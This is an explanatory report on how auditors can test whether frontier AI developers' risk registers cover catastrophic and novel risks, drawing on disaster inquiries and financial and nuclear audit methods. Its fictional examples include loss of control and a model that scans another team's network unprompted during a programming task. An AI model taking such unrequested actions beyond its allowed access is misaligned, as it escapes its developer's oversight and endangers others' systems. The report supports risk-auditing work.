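# Auditing AI risk registers for completeness: catastrophic and novel risks

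## What a risk register is and who audits it

A risk register is an organisation's working list of the risks it has identified. Each entry describes one risk and records who is responsible for it, how serious the organisation judges it to be, what measures are in place against it and when someone will next review it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua et al., 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends making the register the usual way to report risks to senior management.

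Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face the same risks as other technology firms and a few of their own. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or act in ways its developer cannot stop. An auditor who examines such a company's register for completeness checks whether it lists the risks it should, especially rare, very severe and unprecedented ones. This is difficult because the auditor can check existing entries against evidence but has to identify missing risks without an entry to start from.

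### The steps of risk management and their vocabulary

Standards divide risk management into different numbers of steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses five: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. In planning, an organisation decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. The definitions of the other four steps come from ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints unchanged.

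Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. It can draw on historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of the people affected, though historical data can't help with a hazard that has no past case. Analysis means working out the nature of a risk and its level, which combines likelihood with consequences. Evaluation means comparing that level with the criteria from the planning stage to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Treatment means changing the risk, for instance by abandoning the activity, removing the source or making the event less likely. The last three steps work only on identified risks, so they miss any risk that identification misses.

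Treatment in the ISO sense also includes sharing a risk through insurance or knowingly keeping it. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" because neither option makes harm less likely or less severe. The difference is large for a catastrophic risk, because a company could insure itself against claims after a disaster and mark the entry as treated while everyone outside the company faced the same danger as before.

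The terms hazard, event and consequence are also easy to confuse. A hazard is a source of potential harm, an event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the outcome of an event. For example, a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in industrial software is a hazard. A criminal group using the model to break into a power grid's control system is an event, and the resulting blackout and deaths are consequences. One hazard can lead to many events, so a register that lists the hazard may still omit the most important event.

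"Risk" has two meanings in the standards. The ISO vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Ziosi and colleagues favour for frontier AI, ties it to the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, a company can record the blackout as a threat to its revenue and its licence to operate. A note in the ISO text broadens this definition by linking objectives to the needs of all relevant interested parties, but companies may read the note narrowly. An auditor has to find out early which meaning a register uses, because the same blackout can be graded as medium severity under the first and the highest severity under the second.

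Inherent risk is the level of risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Quinn and colleagues mostly use the term "current" risk instead, reasoning that nearly every organisation has already acted on the risks it knows about. The ISO vocabulary notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". A residual score covers only the identified part, so adding up all the scores does not give the company's total risk, even if every score is right.

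### One entry, field by field

Take a fictional AI developer whose register holds 60 entries. The company and all its numbers are invented. Forty-five entries are operational, legal or security risks, such as a data-centre outage, a copyright suit or the theft of customer records. Nine are product harms, such as false medical information from a chatbot. The remaining six are catastrophic:

- biological misuse
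- chemical misuse
- cyber offence, meaning the use of a model to attack computer systems
- automated AI research, in which models speed up AI development beyond what the company's safeguards can keep pace with
- loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it
- theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever copies them to run it without the developer's safeguards

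The entry for cyber offence might look like this.

| Field | Content of the fictional entry | Purpose of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 57 | Lets other documents refer to the entry |
| Category | Catastrophic: cyber offence | Groups related entries |
| Description | A criminal or state-backed group gets past the safeguards of the company's most capable model and uses it to break into a power grid's control systems; hospitals lose power for days and people die | Sets out hazard, event and consequence as one scenario |
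| Risk owner | The vice-president for deployment, by name | Fixes who answers for the risk and has authority to act |
| Inherent risk | Likelihood 4 of 5, severity 5 of 5, score 20 | Level before controls |
| Controls | Capability tests before release; a filter that blocks requests for attacks; monitoring of accounts; an incident response team | Measures that reduce the risk |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 2 of 5, severity 5 of 5, score 10 | Level after controls |
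| Risk indicator | Share of simulated network attacks that the model completes | Signals that the risk is growing |
| Control indicator | Share of attempts to trick the model past its safeguards that succeed | Shows whether the controls work |
| Threshold rule | Once the model completes half of the simulated attacks, fewer than 1 attempt in 200 may succeed before release | Ties the required strength of controls to the size of the risk |
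| Action plan | Hire outside testers to attack the filter by March 2027; budget approved | Next steps, with deadline and resources |
| Status | Open, treatment under way | Current state of the work |
| Dates | First recorded 3 February 2025; last assessed 21 September 2026; next review 21 December 2026 | Shows whether anyone keeps the entry up to date |

The description deserves the most care. Quinn and colleagues ask for a complete scenario that gives the source of the uncertainty, any conditions that make the event easier, the resources affected and the expected result. In their example, a construction crew cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, which takes a company's financial systems offline. An auditor could not tell what an entry covers from a bare label such as "cyber risk". Entry 57 covers outsiders who misuse a model, but not a model that attacks someone's network of its own accord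 during a test. An auditor who reads the wording closely will look for that case under loss of control.

The severity score stays at 5 after controls because they mainly make the attack less likely and do little to limit its harm. The drop in the risk score from 20 to 10 depends entirely on the judgement that likelihood falls from 4 to 2.

Not all of this has to be in one document. Quinn and colleagues keep the register short and record dates, assumptions and who took part in decisions in a separate risk detail record, so an auditor should ask for both. They also describe a risk profile, a ranked selection of the most significant risks that senior management uses to set priorities. US government guidance explicitly distinguishes the profile from a complete inventory. If the fictional company's directors see only a profile, they may never have read entry 57, and an auditor who is given the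 profile by mistake will report gaps that do not exist in the register.

Published sample registers are less detailed than the table above. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include an illustrative register for use in planning audits. It lists five frontier AI risks, each with a rating, a trend and a space for the date of the last assessment. Three of the dates are blank, and there is no column for owners or controls. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers a longer draft register for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It suggests keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This is a sensible way to prune a brainstormed list, but applied strictly, it would exclude unprecedented hazards that researchers have not yet written about.

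### The register and the published framework

AI developers publish a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework, which is a public policy on how a developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour.

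SaferAI, a research organisation, offers the clearest proposal for how register and framework should relate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends that developers keep a continuously updated register of all identified risks, open to every employee. In its summary of the paper, SaferAI distinguishes the register from the risk management policy, which it expects to be "pretty stable". The policy sets the method and the limits, while the register records the current state of each risk and changes as new tests and incidents come in.

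For each risk, Campos and colleagues suggest recording six things:

1. The risk owner.
2. The inherent and residual risk level of the company's riskiest model.
3. Key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
4. The state of the mitigations, with key control indicators that measure how well they work.
5. A mapping between the two kinds of indicator, which states how strong the controls must be once a risk indicator reaches a given level, and how much residual risk the company then expects.
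6. An action plan with timelines, responsibilities and resources.

The second item matters more than it may seem, because a company's riskiest model can be one it has not released, so a score based on the public product may be too low. The fifth item is the most ambitious. In their invented example, a model that reaches 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark triggers a specified level of security, chosen to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. They concede that linking test scores to real-world harm in this way is difficult with current methods. The list has no separate field for the date of the last assessment or the assessors' confidence. Entry 57 takes its dates from the American guidance but also lacks a confidence field.

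A framework cannot replace any of this. It may not say clearly who owns each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 10% on naming an owner for each key risk. A company may also have more than one framework. OpenAI has both its older Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor at such a company would have to ask which definition decides whether a risk enters the register as catastrophic.

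### Who may audit a register

The ISO vocabulary describes a risk management audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for judging whether the arrangements for managing risk are adequate and effective. Because the audit must be independent, the risk owners cannot do it. Nor can the central risk team, which usually knows the register best but would be checking its own work. In the governance structure that Campos and colleagues recommend, that team supports the chief risk officer, challenges management and tracks the risks.

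The first candidate is internal audit, a function inside the company that reports to the board and is independent of management. Professional standards give it unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. Gomez and colleagues see its main strengths as continuity and security, since sensitive material stays inside the company. Its weaknesses are a shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI, and outsiders' suspicion that the company can't judge itself impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists.

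Gomez and colleagues describe a risk-based method in which internal auditors start from a ranked register and spend their time where residual risk is highest. In their sample plan, the review of tests for dangerous cyber capabilities gets 100 days. A risk that nobody entered in the register gets none, so an audit of completeness has to start from evidence that the register did not supply.

Outside auditors are the second possibility. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines their task as rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That information includes staff interviews and governance records, which would include a risk register. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the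 lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Outside access to AI developers is growing, though not chiefly to their risk registers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced on-site assessments by four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

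Regulators could also audit a register where the law lets them demand the register, or they might rely on someone else's audit. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to the public.

A register audit checks whether the company thought of a danger and what it did next, whereas a capability test checks whether a model can do a particular thing. The tester usually has to know beforehand what to look for. The fictional developer could run excellent tests for all six of its catastrophic risks and still lack a seventh entry that it needs. It could also list the right risk but test for it poorly. One of the five risks in the sample register from Gomez and colleagues is that a dangerous-capability evaluation fails to detect a real capability.

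Auditors can do some of this work without access to a model. Gomez and colleagues note that METR used only procedural documents to review how OpenAI had checked whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capability levels. But documents can mislead, and Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax. It had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but still left known software flaws unpatched, which led to a major data breach. An auditor of entry 57 would therefore want to see the filter's test results and the monitoring team's logs as well as the entry itself.

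### What outsiders can see

AI developers do not publish their internal registers, and public documents do not show whether every leading developer keeps one in the form described here. Evidence about what these companies track comes from their frameworks, their reports on individual models, known incidents and occasional outside reviews. It also comes from general accounts such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use, safeguards at release and incident handling.

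Companies choose most of what goes into these sources, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A framework is also weak evidence of what a company's register contains. The register may have a careful entry, with an owner and a budget, for a risk that the framework omits, or a neglected entry for a risk that has a whole chapter in the framework.

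## What past registers left out before disasters struck their owners

AI developers keep their risk registers private, so the best evidence of how registers fail comes from other organisations, whose documents became public through official inquiries into disasters. The four cases below involve an oil well, a country's pandemic plans, a post office and a block of flats. Each organisation had a register or something close to one, and senior people had seen it. In some cases the risk that led to the disaster was missing, while in others it was listed under the wrong consequence, scored too low, or recorded but not acted on.

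### BP's Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over the next 87 days. BP operated the well and had hired the rig and its crew from Transocean.

A BP standard from January 2009 required every facility to keep a risk register with a description of each risk and a plan for managing it, and asked managers to look for dangers that staff had grown used to. The engineers who planned the Macondo well kept their register in a spreadsheet. According to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, then the US offshore drilling regulator, they identified 23 risks and filed all of them under cost, production or schedule, leaving the health and safety category empty. They filed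 loss of well control, the kind of event that later killed eleven people, under cost.

This choice of category shaped the score. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that the team rated an uncontrolled well event as "medium", with a loss of $1 million to $3 million. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig, so the worst outcome in the register equalled two to six days' rent. The team based its estimate on events it had experienced directly and seems to have had in mind a lost section of well, perhaps because of a stuck pipe. BP's rules required further reduction of a risk at this level only "where cost beneficial", so BP accepted it and planned nothing more. The Chemical Safety Board found no document in which BP analysed whether its safeguards against a blowout worked.

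The engineers were following the method they had, which defined risks as uncertain future events that could have "an impact on the delivery of well objectives". This definition is close to ISO's, and under it a blowout is mainly a delay and an expense. BP had developed a stricter method after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, but its drilling unit in the Gulf was only starting to adopt it when the rig exploded.

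The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a separate federal inquiry, described a demanding peer review of the well plan by specialists from outside the project before drilling. BP had no equivalent review once drilling began. Almost every decision that the chief counsel's team linked to the blowout came after that point, and the team saw no sign that anyone was still using the register.

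BOEMRE likewise found no sign that BP used the register to analyze risks after 20 June 2009, ten months before the disaster. But the Chemical Safety Board's account implies that BP completed the register in January 2010. A dated record of changes would show which account is right.

On 8 March 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon took about 30 minutes to notice a kick, an inflow of oil or gas that can turn into a blowout. This gave the engineers a new reason to review the risk register, but BP did not investigate the delay. On 20 April, the crew again noticed a kick too late, and the well blew out.

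BP did recognise blowouts as a deadly danger elsewhere in its paperwork. In January 2010, under a separate process for major accidents, it ranked them among the two greatest risks of its drilling in the Gulf and placed the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk group. But the resulting action plans covered only rigs that BP owned, and the only one it owned in the Gulf was not the Deepwater Horizon. An auditor who only checked the ranking for the word "blowout" would have missed this gap.

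### Britain's pandemic planning

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the emergencies that could strike the country and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Pandemic influenza was the most serious civil emergency in these assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. Officials put its likelihood at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century.

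The planners considered other new diseases only on a small scale. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) compares the two scenarios in the 2019 assessment. An influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, whereas an outbreak of another emerging disease would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200. No scenario covered a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, and the inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024) said the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

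The figure of 200 deaths was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which was also caused by a coronavirus but never became a pandemic. In 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that an outbreak on this scale was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based its scenario solely on SARS. The 2019 version also assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, so the low number reflected the planners' own assumption rather than a forecast.

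One of the controls, a national contingency plan for SARS, may never have existed, although the assessments referred to it repeatedly between 2008 and 2019. When the inquiry asked the government for such a plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written, one of them purely for internal use. The inquiry was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. A reviewer could have discovered the problem years earlier by asking to see the document.

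The government had mostly reviewed the assessment internally. The chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, recommended the 2013 edition to the prime minister for approval but asked for more attention to preventing emergencies. He raised this twice more in 2014. The first external review began only in January 2021, a year into the pandemic, when officials commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering. In its response to the inquiry, the UK government has since said that it has brought "greater external challenge" into the process.

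Registers in other parts of the UK had different faults. Northern Ireland's health department recorded in its 2018/2019 register that the health service might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that too little was done about this warning, and heard that the department lacked the resources to act on it. The Welsh government's 2019 corporate register used a single term, "disruption event", for every kind of civil emergency and did not address pandemic influenza specifically. The government's most senior official later conceded that such general entries had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

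### Horizon and the Post Office

The Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters managed many of the branches, and when Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted some of them for theft or false accounting. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon had caused unexplained shortfalls. Computer Weekly, a trade publication that has long followed the case, calls it one of the biggest miscarriages of justice in British history.

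By autumn 2013 the Post Office had received serious warnings about its prosecutions in an interim report from Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, and in advice from a barrister, Simon Clarke. In November the board's audit and risk committee received a list of the company's main risks, with "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system" at the top. A paper for the board two days later explained that if the company failed to contain the allegations, they could damage its partnerships, its expansion and public confidence.

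Dawson and Steward (2024), in *Report 2 for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*, found no hint in these papers that the Post Office might have been prosecuting innocent people for years. The inquiry instructed them as governance experts, and their conclusions are opinions, not the inquiry's findings. In their view, the wording made executives more inclined to defend the technology and less inclined to look at the prosecutions.

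That seems right, because how an entry describes a risk largely determines which controls look sensible. If the entry describes the hazard as an allegation, the obvious control is a rebuttal, whereas if it describes the hazard as the conviction of innocent people, the company has to stop prosecuting and review old cases. The November entry described what the sociologist Michael Power calls a secondary risk, which is the risk that the people managing the real risk will be blamed.

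The company's earlier evidence for Horizon's reliability was also weak. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes an internal 2010 review that cleared the system. Rod Ismay, who wrote the review, had relied on the company's IT staff and on a Fujitsu engineer responsible for designing and maintaining Horizon. Asked at the inquiry how this could be objective, Ismay replied, "Short of doing an audit, I don't know what else I could have done".

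The committee and the board were paying attention to Horizon in 2013, so the register had not hidden it from them. The state, which owned the Post Office, also came to treat it as a major risk. At the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), a witness from UK Government Investments, which manages the state's shareholding, agreed that the Post Office was "easily" the greatest risk to the shareholder among the assets in the witness's portfolio. The witness also described a bottom-up system in which each team fills in its own register and the results feed into reports to the board. Senior readers in such a system see risks as the teams framed them. But the witness took over risk reporting only in late 2020, so the testimony cannot show what the government's register contained in 2013.

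### Grenfell Tower's managers

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. The fire killed 72 people, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On*. The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation managed the building for the local council.

The organisation's register, called a corporate risk map, set out its risks, the harm each could do and the measures against it. The public inquiry found that the organisation had identified health and safety as a strategic risk and knew that failure could mean serious injury or death (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024). The register recorded both the risk and this consequence. A board committee for finance, audit and risk was responsible for fire safety and received a report every March.

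Bad news did not reach the board. In 2009 a consultant listed 19 ways in which it believed the organisation was breaking fire safety law. The board paper said that the consultant's report had arrived but did not mention the breaches. After a small fire in 2010, smoke leaked into the lobbies on eight floors of the tower and some residents believed they were trapped, but the board was told the leakage was relatively minor. In March 2014 the London Fire Brigade issued a formal notice about the tower's broken smoke ventilation. The chief executive's report for the next board meeting did not mention the notice, an omission that Moore-Bick and colleagues say "can only have been deliberate".

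The board did know about some of the problems. *Six key failures in the way Grenfell Tower was managed*, from the trade magazine Inside Housing, reports that board papers recorded 1,400 unfinished fire safety actions across the organisation's buildings by March 2014. Notes of board meetings show that the organisation decided not to tell the fire brigade about this backlog. A 2013 audit had already criticised the organisation's control of risk. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*, the audit described the possible consequences in legal terms, warning that the shortcomings could expose the business and its managers to "corporate and personal liabilities".

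From 2015, a finance director with no training or experience in fire safety was responsible for it and depended on one health and safety manager. The inquiry judged that this manager probably had more duties than one person could handle. An auditor who only checked whether the entry named an owner would have missed both problems.

"Health and safety" is also a very broad heading, and its presence does not show whether anyone had considered that the tower's cladding might burn. The fire brigade issued a general warning about combustible façades in 2017. The organisation's fire risk assessor responded by assuring it that the cladding met building regulations, but later accepted that the assessor's knowledge of this subject was "limited".

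### Matching each failure with a test

Different audit tests suit the different failures.

| Failure | Examples | Test that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is absent | A pandemic of a new disease other than influenza; wrongful prosecutions at the Post Office | Compare the register with outside lists; check whether staff used methods for finding unfamiliar hazards; trace outside warnings into the register |
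| The risk is under the wrong consequence | A loss of well control as a cost; faults in Horizon as damaging allegations | Compare the wording of each entry with criteria that define risk as harm to people |
| The score is too low | A loss of well control at $1 million to $3 million; a new disease at 200 deaths | Ask which scenario and what evidence the score rests on, and how confident the assessors were |
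| The organisation recorded the risk and did not use the entry | Blowout plans that left out hired rigs; Northern Ireland's warning; fire safety at Grenfell | Check the owner, the review dates and the record of changes; follow planned actions to completion |

These failures are less distinct than they look in the table. Whether the British assessment omitted a coronavirus pandemic depends on how broadly one reads its entries. It covered the risk under "emerging infectious disease", with far too low a score, but not in its scenarios of pandemic size. An auditor who checked only the headings would have recorded the pandemic as covered, and would have done the same for Horizon in the Post Office's list. Reading the scenario behind each heading takes longer but would have exposed both gaps.

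One failure can also cause the next. At Macondo, the register listed the wrong consequence, which led to a low score, so no one had to act. If an auditor had challenged only the number and the engineers had raised their estimate to $50 million, the risk might have moved up a grade. But the register would still have listed no deaths, and any further spending could have been justified only by the money it might save.

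The fictional AI developer from the previous section could make the same mistake with entry 57. If it described the risk as "press reports that criminals use our model", the natural owner would be the head of communications, and the natural control would be a prepared statement. The entry would no longer mention the power grid or the hospitals, although the register would still include the category "cyber offence".

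Ordinary review was poor at catching these omissions. The peer reviewers at BP, the British chief scientific adviser and the Post Office's audit committee had competence or authority, but they worked mostly from what the organisation gave them. The most useful evidence was outside that material, in a slow response to a well kick, an accountants' report, a consultant's list of breaches, and recent human infections with two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS.

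### How far the four cases can be trusted

All four cases are known because an inquiry published the documents after a disaster. They show that registers can fail in these ways, but not how often they do or how much a poor register adds to the danger.

Finding a serious gap in all four registers is weak evidence that gaps contribute to disasters if most organisations have such gaps anyway. Suppose that gaps have no effect on disasters and that 90% of large organisations have one. The chance of finding a gap in all four of four randomly chosen disasters would then be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If only 30% of organisations had a gap, the chance would be below 1%, and four out of four would suggest a real connection. To find out how common gaps are, one would have to examine the registers of similar organisations that escaped disaster. The four cases here were also selected partly because investigators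 had found something wrong with how the organisation handled its risks, which made gaps more likely to turn up than in a random sample.

BP's files allow a limited comparison with projects that had no disaster. In a draft plan from January 2010, based on interviews with its own team leaders and risk staff, the Gulf drilling unit noted that in many cases "major hazard and accident risks are not included in register". The gap at Macondo was therefore probably common among BP's projects in the Gulf, most of which never had a blowout, so it is a poor predictor of which well will fail. The gap may still be worth closing, because a fault that is usually harmless can be deadly once several other things go wrong.

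A better register might also not have prevented the disasters. The blowout followed a failed cement barrier and a pressure test that the crew misread, and a spreadsheet onshore could not have corrected that reading the same evening. BP's engineers also bypassed other procedures, so they might have ignored a well-written register entry too. After the Deepwater Horizon took over drilling in February 2010, they put only three decisions through the company's formal process for assessing changes, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The strongest evidence that the register mattered comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which documents that the "medium" score removed any duty to reduce the risk before drilling started.

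Hindsight also makes the warnings that came true stand out from the many that didn't. Grenfell's managers had 1,400 unfinished actions in 2014, ranging from complex work to trivial repairs. An auditor at the time could have seen that the backlog was dangerous, but not which item, if any, would matter most.

Several witnesses and departments told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the pandemic had been a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, said that it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her staff could not have handled many pandemic scenarios. These arguments have some merit, because experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat of its kind, and the inquiry accepts that it still is.

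The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the "black swan" label because SARS and MERS had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. It has the better argument, since planners could have grouped diseases into a short list by how they spread and included a large outbreak of an unfamiliar one. This would not have required them to predict Covid-19 or write a scenario for every virus. The 2022 assessment adopted more generic scenarios of this sort. The inquiry's *About this module* also recommends an end to reliance on single worst-case scenarios.

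To limit hindsight fairly, we can ask what an auditor could have concluded from documents that existed before the disaster. The Post Office is the clearest case by that standard. The accountants' report was four months old when the committee discussed its list, and the prosecutions had been going on for years, so an auditor would not have needed to forecast anything. Macondo comes close, since BP had ranked blowouts as a leading danger in one document and estimated the cost of a loss of well control at a few days' rent in another. The pandemic gap was visible but easier to excuse. At Grenfell, an auditor could have established that the organisation was failing to manage fire safety, though perhaps not that the cladding would kill people.

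Successes are much harder to document, because inquiries rarely investigate a disaster that did not happen. In a 2013 letter to the prime minister, Walport, who had seen the British assessment in use, wrote that it served fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but unevenly for decisions about preventing them. That is one adviser's judgement, without an example of an emergency in which the assessment made the difference. The action plans against blowouts did apply to BP's own rig in the Gulf, but blowouts are so rare that a few years without one on a single rig would prove little. Convincing evidence would need a dated entry, an action that followed from it and a later incident in which that action limited the harm.

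## What an auditor can mean by a complete register

The inquiries into Macondo, Covid-19, Horizon and Grenfell could compare a register with what later happened, but an auditor who arrives before any disaster can't. No audit can show that a register contains every risk, though "complete" also has narrower meanings that an auditor can test.

### The case against auditing completeness

The sceptical argument has three premises:

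1. A register is complete only if it contains every risk that belongs in it.
2. To check this, an auditor must compare the register with a full list of those risks.
3. Nobody has a full list, because some risks are unknown.

If all three are true, nobody can audit completeness.

The third premise is true if "unknown" means unknown to everyone. But someone knew about most of the omitted risks in the previous section. Forensic accountants had warned the Post Office about its prosecutions, and virologists knew about SARS and MERS. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe a useful distinction from the petroleum industry. A risk is "known" once the company has formally documented it, with either a plan to reduce it or management's signed acceptance. It is "unknown" if the institution did not expect it, even if one of its employees did.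 Many risks that are unknown in this sense are easy to list, because someone has already described them.

The second premise rests on a confusion between proving completeness and disproving it. An auditor can show that a register is incomplete by finding a single hazard that belongs in it and is missing, which doesn't require a full list of hazards. Finding no gaps doesn't prove that the register is complete, though it is stronger evidence after a long and varied search than after a short one.

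The first premise sets a stricter standard than almost any reader of an audit needs. Directors can accept a register that omits a thousand trivial risks, as long as it omits no large ones. But to show that every missing risk is small, an auditor would have to know something about the size of hazards that nobody has identified. So even under this looser standard, an auditor cannot rule out a large hazard that nobody has thought of.

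### Four claims an auditor can test

Instead of "complete", an auditor can test one of four narrower claims:

- **An outside list.** Every catastrophic risk on a named published list has a matching entry, or the company has recorded why it doesn't need one.
- **A stated scope.** The company has looked for risks in every model, activity and type of harm that the register is supposed to cover.
- **The evidence the company already holds.** Every serious warning in its files led to an entry or to a reasoned decision against one.
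- **A search of stated method and effort.** Named people used named methods for a stated number of days, and the register contains every relevant risk they found.

Each claim can be true of a poor register. A register that matches an outside list omits the same risks as the list, and a company that chooses the list can choose one that is easy to match.

A company can also make its register complete by narrowing the scope. If the fictional developer limits its register to models it has released, the register can leave out a dangerous model still in internal testing. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register document the scope and assumptions behind the search for risks, the methods used and each later change. With that record, an auditor can see whether the scope shrank just as a difficult risk came up.

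An unclear scope can make a claim impossible to test. In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that none of the threat models it left unevaluated "represents a substantial amount of risk". Collman and colleagues object that the same policy recognised highly persuasive models as a potential danger but made no commitments about them, because Anthropic did not yet understand the capability well enough. The objection is fair if Anthropic meant all risks. But the policy asks for the case "for each capability threshold", so Anthropic may have meant only threats connected with a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons. An auditor would have to settle which scope applies before looking for a counterexample.

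Checking a register against existing evidence favours companies that collect little of it. If a developer runs few tests and has no system for reporting incidents, its files contain few warnings and its register passes easily. An auditor should therefore report how much evidence there was to check.

A long and competent search can still miss hazards. But of the four, only a search can find a hazard that no document mentions, so it is especially important for unprecedented hazards.

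### Starting outside the register

Financial auditors have a similar problem with debts. A company that wants to look healthier may leave a debt out of its books, and an auditor who checks only the recorded debts will not find it. Auditors therefore check the books against the invoices to see whether the recorded items are real, and the invoices against the books to see whether anything is missing. The second procedure is called tracing.

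The standard example is the search for unrecorded liabilities. Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December. The auditor looks up the invoice and delivery note for each payment made in the first weeks of January. If the company paid $80,000 on 20 January for computer chips that arrived on 12 December, it already owed the money at the end of the year, so the December accounts should include the debt. The auditor may also ask regular suppliers what the company owes them. It makes sense to include suppliers with a recorded balance of zero, since the company may owe them money it hasn't recorded.

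A tracing test of a risk register starts from evidence outside the register, such as incident reports, test logs and letters from outside researchers. The auditor picks the documents so that the risk team can't steer the choice, then decides whether each one describes a hazard within the register's scope. If it does, the auditor looks for an entry that covers the hazard or a dated decision to leave it out. If neither exists, the auditor has found a gap.

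For example, the fictional developer's test logs might show that a model scanned another team's network during a routine programming task without being told to. Entry 57 does not cover this, so the auditor would read the entry on loss of control. If that entry's scenario did not fit either, the auditor would ask who had seen the log and what they had decided.

Suppose the auditor finds 40 documents that describe hazards within scope. Thirty-one lead to an entry, five lead to a reasoned rejection and four lead to nothing. The failure rate for warnings that reached the company in writing is 10%. The share of the company's risks missing from the register could be higher or lower, because several warnings can concern the same hazard and some hazards have produced no warning.

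Debts are easier to trace than hazards. Nearly every debt eventually leads to a payment or a demand for one, and the bank keeps its own record of payments. An unprecedented hazard may leave no trace until it causes harm. Accounting rules also settle most questions about what counts as a debt, but engineers may disagree about whether an odd test result points to a hazard.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

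Nuclear engineers have argued about missing risks since the 1970s. They use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the doubt about total risk that comes from what an analysis leaves out.

An early dispute concerned the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, which estimated the probability and consequences of accidents at US nuclear power plants. The analysts used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They combined these with fault trees, which work backwards from the failure of a system to its possible causes. They selected a fairly small number of accident sequences, from a vast number of possible ones, that they considered important for core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts.

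In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a group under Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that such trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. They said analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted "only small contributions". They called an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By that standard, omitting a sequence is significant if including it would raise the estimated yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but not if it would raise the estimate only to 1.2 in 10,000.

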